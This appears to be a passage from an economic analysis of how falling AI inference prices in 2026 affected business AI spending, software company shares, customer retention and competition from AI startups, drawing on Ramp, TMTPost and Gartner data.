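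People in the AI business call it the Jevons effect when use grows faster than the price falls. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. IMD gives internet bandwidth as a modern example. Once sending data became cheap, companies started streaming video as well as sending emails, and their spending on connections did not collapse with the price.

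Rising spending doesn't prove that the elasticity is above 1, though. Use also grows because models improve and people find new things to do with them, and some of that growth would have happened at the old price.

Spending on software also depends on the elasticity of demand for it, but cheaper inference has a much smaller effect here. If inference makes up 10% of a program's price and the seller passes on the whole 12.7-fold fall, the program gets about 9% cheaper. Total spending on it would rise by 2% with an elasticity of 1.2 and fall by 2% with an elasticity of 0.8. Even if inference made up 40% of the price, spending would change by only about 10% in either direction. Cheaper inference could therefore greatly change the market for AI while hardly changing what customers spend on most existing software.

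### What businesses spent on AI in 2026

Use of AI grew fast. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company's own models were processing seven billion tokens per minute through direct API use. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the figure was nearly 32 billion a year later, about 4.6 times as many.

Spending rose too. Google Cloud's revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google Cloud also sells storage and computing time, so we can't tell from this figure what customers paid per token. But the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which comes almost entirely from AI, grew 3.5-fold from the start of the year to August.

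Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, used payments by Ramp's business customers to estimate that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers. In October that 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spent $16.32. The June edition of the same index reported $7,500 and $11.38, according to The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*. Ramp revises its estimates, so part of the increase may not be real growth.

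The median firm spends about $196 per employee per year. In an Atlanta Fed survey (2026), more than half of firms expected to spend $200 or less per employee in 2026. The agreement is a little surprising, because Ramp's customers are unusually keen on technology. About 56% of them paid for AI in August, while only 22% of businesses in a Census Bureau survey reported using it (Сизов, 2026, *Витрати на штучний інтелект на одного працівника в провідних компаніях США впали*).

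There are so few big spenders that a small change in their behavior can look like a change in the whole market. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that median monthly spending per employee among the top 1% fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. But Ramp first estimated July's figure at about $7,400, then raised it by 8% when late transactions arrived. If late transactions raised the August figure by the same proportion, the fall would be under 3%. Spending may also have dipped because many engineers take holidays in August.

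The alarm didn't last long. On 4 November, SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) described the heaviest spenders as having peaked in July. A week later, Kharazian reported that their spending had risen 9% in October and that AI spending by all of Ramp's customers had reached a new peak.

Companies had become more careful about AI spending, though. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding tool that cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month, IMD reported. Uber then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). Other firms made cheaper models the default for their staff. Roytburg reported that Amazon and Meta had scrapped leaderboards that ranked employees by token use.

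These budget limits don't necessarily threaten AI developers' revenue. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Meta was using 70 trillion tokens a month in February and spending at least $50,000 per employee per year at list prices, but accounted for only 3% to 5% of Anthropic's business. SemiAnalysis thought the heaviest users were unlikely to cut back during the rest of 2026.

Ramp's October figures allow a rough estimate of the elasticity. Total AI spending rose 1.65%, while the average price per million tokens fell 21% over about a month. If the periods match and the spending was all on tokens, use grew about 29%, which implies an elasticity of 1.07, just high enough for price cuts to increase spending. But if use would have grown 5% that month anyway, the elasticity would be 0.86, and price cuts would have reduced total spending. The average price also falls when customers switch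 to cheaper models, so one month of data isn't enough to tell whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

Customer-support departments account for much of the recent growth in AI spending. Their share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, though engineering still had 72%. Kharazian expects support teams to rely on cheaper, faster models, which would limit how much their growth adds to spending. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) also describes an opposing trend, the growing use of image and video models, which cost far more to run than text models.

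People's working hours may also limit how much AI use grows as the price falls. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Agents that worked around the clock without supervision would spread use more evenly over the week. As long as employees start most of the work, their hours will limit growth in demand unless each request uses many more tokens.

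### The fall in software shares

Investors began to worry about software firms before most of the year's price cuts. On 30 January, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapt Claude Cowork, an assistant that writes documents and organizes files, to fields such as law and finance. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each fell more than 15%, as Zahn (2026) reported in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*. The selling began with companies that sell legal software and data, then spread across the sector, according to Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026). Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) put the loss over six trading days at about $830 billion, which is less than the figure in its headline.

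The fear wasn't new. *Global software stocks extend losses amid fears over AI-led disruption* (Lee and Salve, 2026) reported that technology shares around the world had been under pressure for months. In February, WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork's Debut* (2026) reported that Salesforce shares were down 28% since the start of the year and about 45% over 12 months, which means they had already fallen roughly 24% in the months before the year began.

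Software shares dropped again between 20 and 24 February. They partly recovered when Anthropic announced partnerships with some of the companies investors thought it would harm, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*.

TMTPost's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026) has the longest record, covering 153 listed business-software companies. Its index gives each company equal weight, regardless of size.

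| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| iShares software fund (Axios) | January 2026 | −15% |
| iShares software fund (Axios) | Six trading days to 3 February | More than −14% |
| S&P software and services index (WTOP) | Start of 2026 to February | −21% |
| 153 software companies (TMTPost) | Start of 2026 to 10 April | −23.8% |
| 153 software companies (TMTPost) | Low point to 10 November | +25.0% |

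The two figures for the iShares fund overlap by several days, so they can't be added. TMTPost's figure for April fits the other reports, which had found a fall of about a fifth by February. The 25% recovery didn't fully reverse the fall, because it started from a smaller base. A share that falls from $100 to $76.20 and then gains 25% is worth about $95, so the index was still about 5% below where it started the year.

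TMTPost attributes the recovery to company results and orders, which it says quickly disproved the pessimism. Some results fit this account, such as Salesforce's rising seat numbers and Figma's fast revenue growth, but Canva's lowered forecast doesn't. Share prices also depend on profits many years ahead. A customer with a three-year contract can't leave in the first six months, so good results in 2026 can't rule out losses in 2029.

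Cheaper inference probably didn't cause the February fall in software shares. News about what AI could do set it off. Video-game shares had fallen the week before for a similar reason, when Google began to release a tool that creates interactive worlds from a prompt, according to The Wealth Advisor's *‘Get Me Out’*. The average price that American businesses paid per token didn't peak until March, and Zhu's quality-adjusted index hardly changed in the first half of the year. Software shares then recovered over months when token prices fell steeply. If cheap inference were the main threat to software firms, their shares would more likely have fallen as token prices did.

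The timing isn't conclusive, because investors may have expected the price cuts, and software shares also move with the rest of the stock market. Cost and capability are also hard to separate, because an assistant that reviews contracts threatens legal software only if it is both good enough and cheap enough to replace it.

Asia Times distinguishes between the pressure that AI's capabilities put on software firms and the pressure from its cost. Cheaper inference would ease the cost problem that worried Figma's investors, but it would make a capable rival such as Cowork more dangerous. A general index of software shares combines these opposing effects, so it can't show what a 47% quarterly fall in the cost of AI performance is worth to the industry.

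### Why customers stay

Most companies don't seem to be paying for AI by canceling software. TMTPost cites a September 2026 survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, in which about $55 of every $100 in new business spending on AI came from new budgets and $22 from existing software budgets. Of that $22, about $13 went to AI upgrades from the same supplier and only $9 to AI startups. The survey can't show how much faster ordinary software budgets would have grown without AI.

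Established suppliers hold the records that an AI system needs. Christian Klein, chief executive of the business-software company SAP, argues that AI systems differ less in their models than in whether they understand how a particular company works. Klein has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is reasonable. An agent that handles refunds needs the customer's order history, the refund rules and a list of who may approve exceptions. The company's current supplier usually has all of these, while a new one would have to copy them and keep the copies up to date.

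Suppliers of customer-relationship software have kept their users so far. In an Andreessen Horowitz survey, 88% of respondents said their use of the software hadn't fallen over the past year. TMTPost suggests that AI made these programs more useful by filling in records that salespeople used to neglect. Revenue could still fall, though, because a team of 10 people with good AI tools may use the software as heavily as 15 people did before.

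Legal responsibility also favors established firms. IMD points out that a model can't sign an audit, hold a license or answer a malpractice suit, and concludes that AI developers will have to sell through existing firms in regulated markets.

Companies seem more cautious where mistakes are expensive. TMTPost cites a survey by BetterCloud, which sells tools for managing software, on which departments were testing or using autonomous agents. The share was 84% for IT, 46% for customer support, 17% for finance and purchasing, and 10% for legal departments. Companies that sell to lawyers were among the hardest hit in the February fall, even though legal departments were the least likely to be testing or using agents.

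AI can also help an established supplier sell upgrades. According to TMTPost, agents may shorten the design and building stage of a move to new accounting and operations software from six to nine months to two or three. That removes a common reason for putting off an upgrade, but also makes it easier for customers to leave for a competitor. If agents cut the $240 switching cost in the earlier pricing example to $80, the most the supplier could charge above a rival's price would drop from $20 a month to less than $7.

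### New rivals and in-house software

Some AI startups are growing quickly. TMTPost reports that the annualized revenue of Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, rose from $200 million to more than $400 million between May and October 2026. Cognition, which makes coding agents, went from $492 million to $1 billion in four months. Legora, which serves lawyers, passed $200 million, and Glean, which searches companies' internal documents, reached $300 million.

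Together these four startups bring in about $1.9 billion a year, or half a percent of the $384.8 billion that Gartner estimates companies spent on application software in 2024. Even if their revenue doubled every year until late 2030, it would reach about $30 billion, less than 4% of the $812.6 billion Gartner forecasts for that year.

But this comparison can understate the effect of new rivals on established firms. A startup that charges a third of the usual price takes $3 of sales from its competitors for every $1 it earns. If many startups did this, the market could shrink in dollars while more people used more software. Gartner, however, expects the market to grow. Even without the $234 billion it thinks agents could put at risk, its forecast for 2030 would be about $579 billion, 50% more than in 2024.

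Software executives report more competition, according to a survey of 200 leaders of software platforms by the payments company Stripe. But customers don't always have to choose between old suppliers and new ones. Okta, which manages employees' logins, found that the 30 leading AI applications used by its business customers came from both startups and established companies. It concluded that companies were probably trying startups for new uses while expanding their use of older suppliers.

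AI developers may gain more of the market than the startups do, since they can sell to both established software firms and those firms' customers. Salesforce expected to pay Anthropic about $300 million for tokens in 2026, according to TMTPost. Salesforce also owns shares in Anthropic, has made Claude the default model in Slack and is developing models of its own. In August it put its whole customer-management system inside Claude, in a product called Claudeforce, as Rike and Buchanan (2026) reported in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.

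This gives Salesforce access to people who already work in Claude all day. But they may come to see Claude as the product and Salesforce as a database behind it, which would make the database easier to replace. Salesforce's plan to charge for outside agents may be partly a defense against this.

There is still little evidence that customers are replacing the business software they buy with programs they write themselves. In March 2026, the investment bank Jefferies asked chief information officers which existing spending they were likely to cut heavily to make room for AI. According to the survey results TMTPost cites, 71% named IT services, such as outside firms that install and adapt software, while only 12% named back-office applications. This suggests that AI is replacing hired programmers sooner than finished products.

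The best-documented cases of building instead of buying are the in-house AI models of Canva, Cursor and Wix, which are all software companies. Wix's app builder, Base44, is a better test of whether ordinary customers will make their own software. Some of the apps they create presumably replace programs they would otherwise have bought, while others do jobs that no program on the market did. It is too early to tell how many customers will want to maintain what they built.
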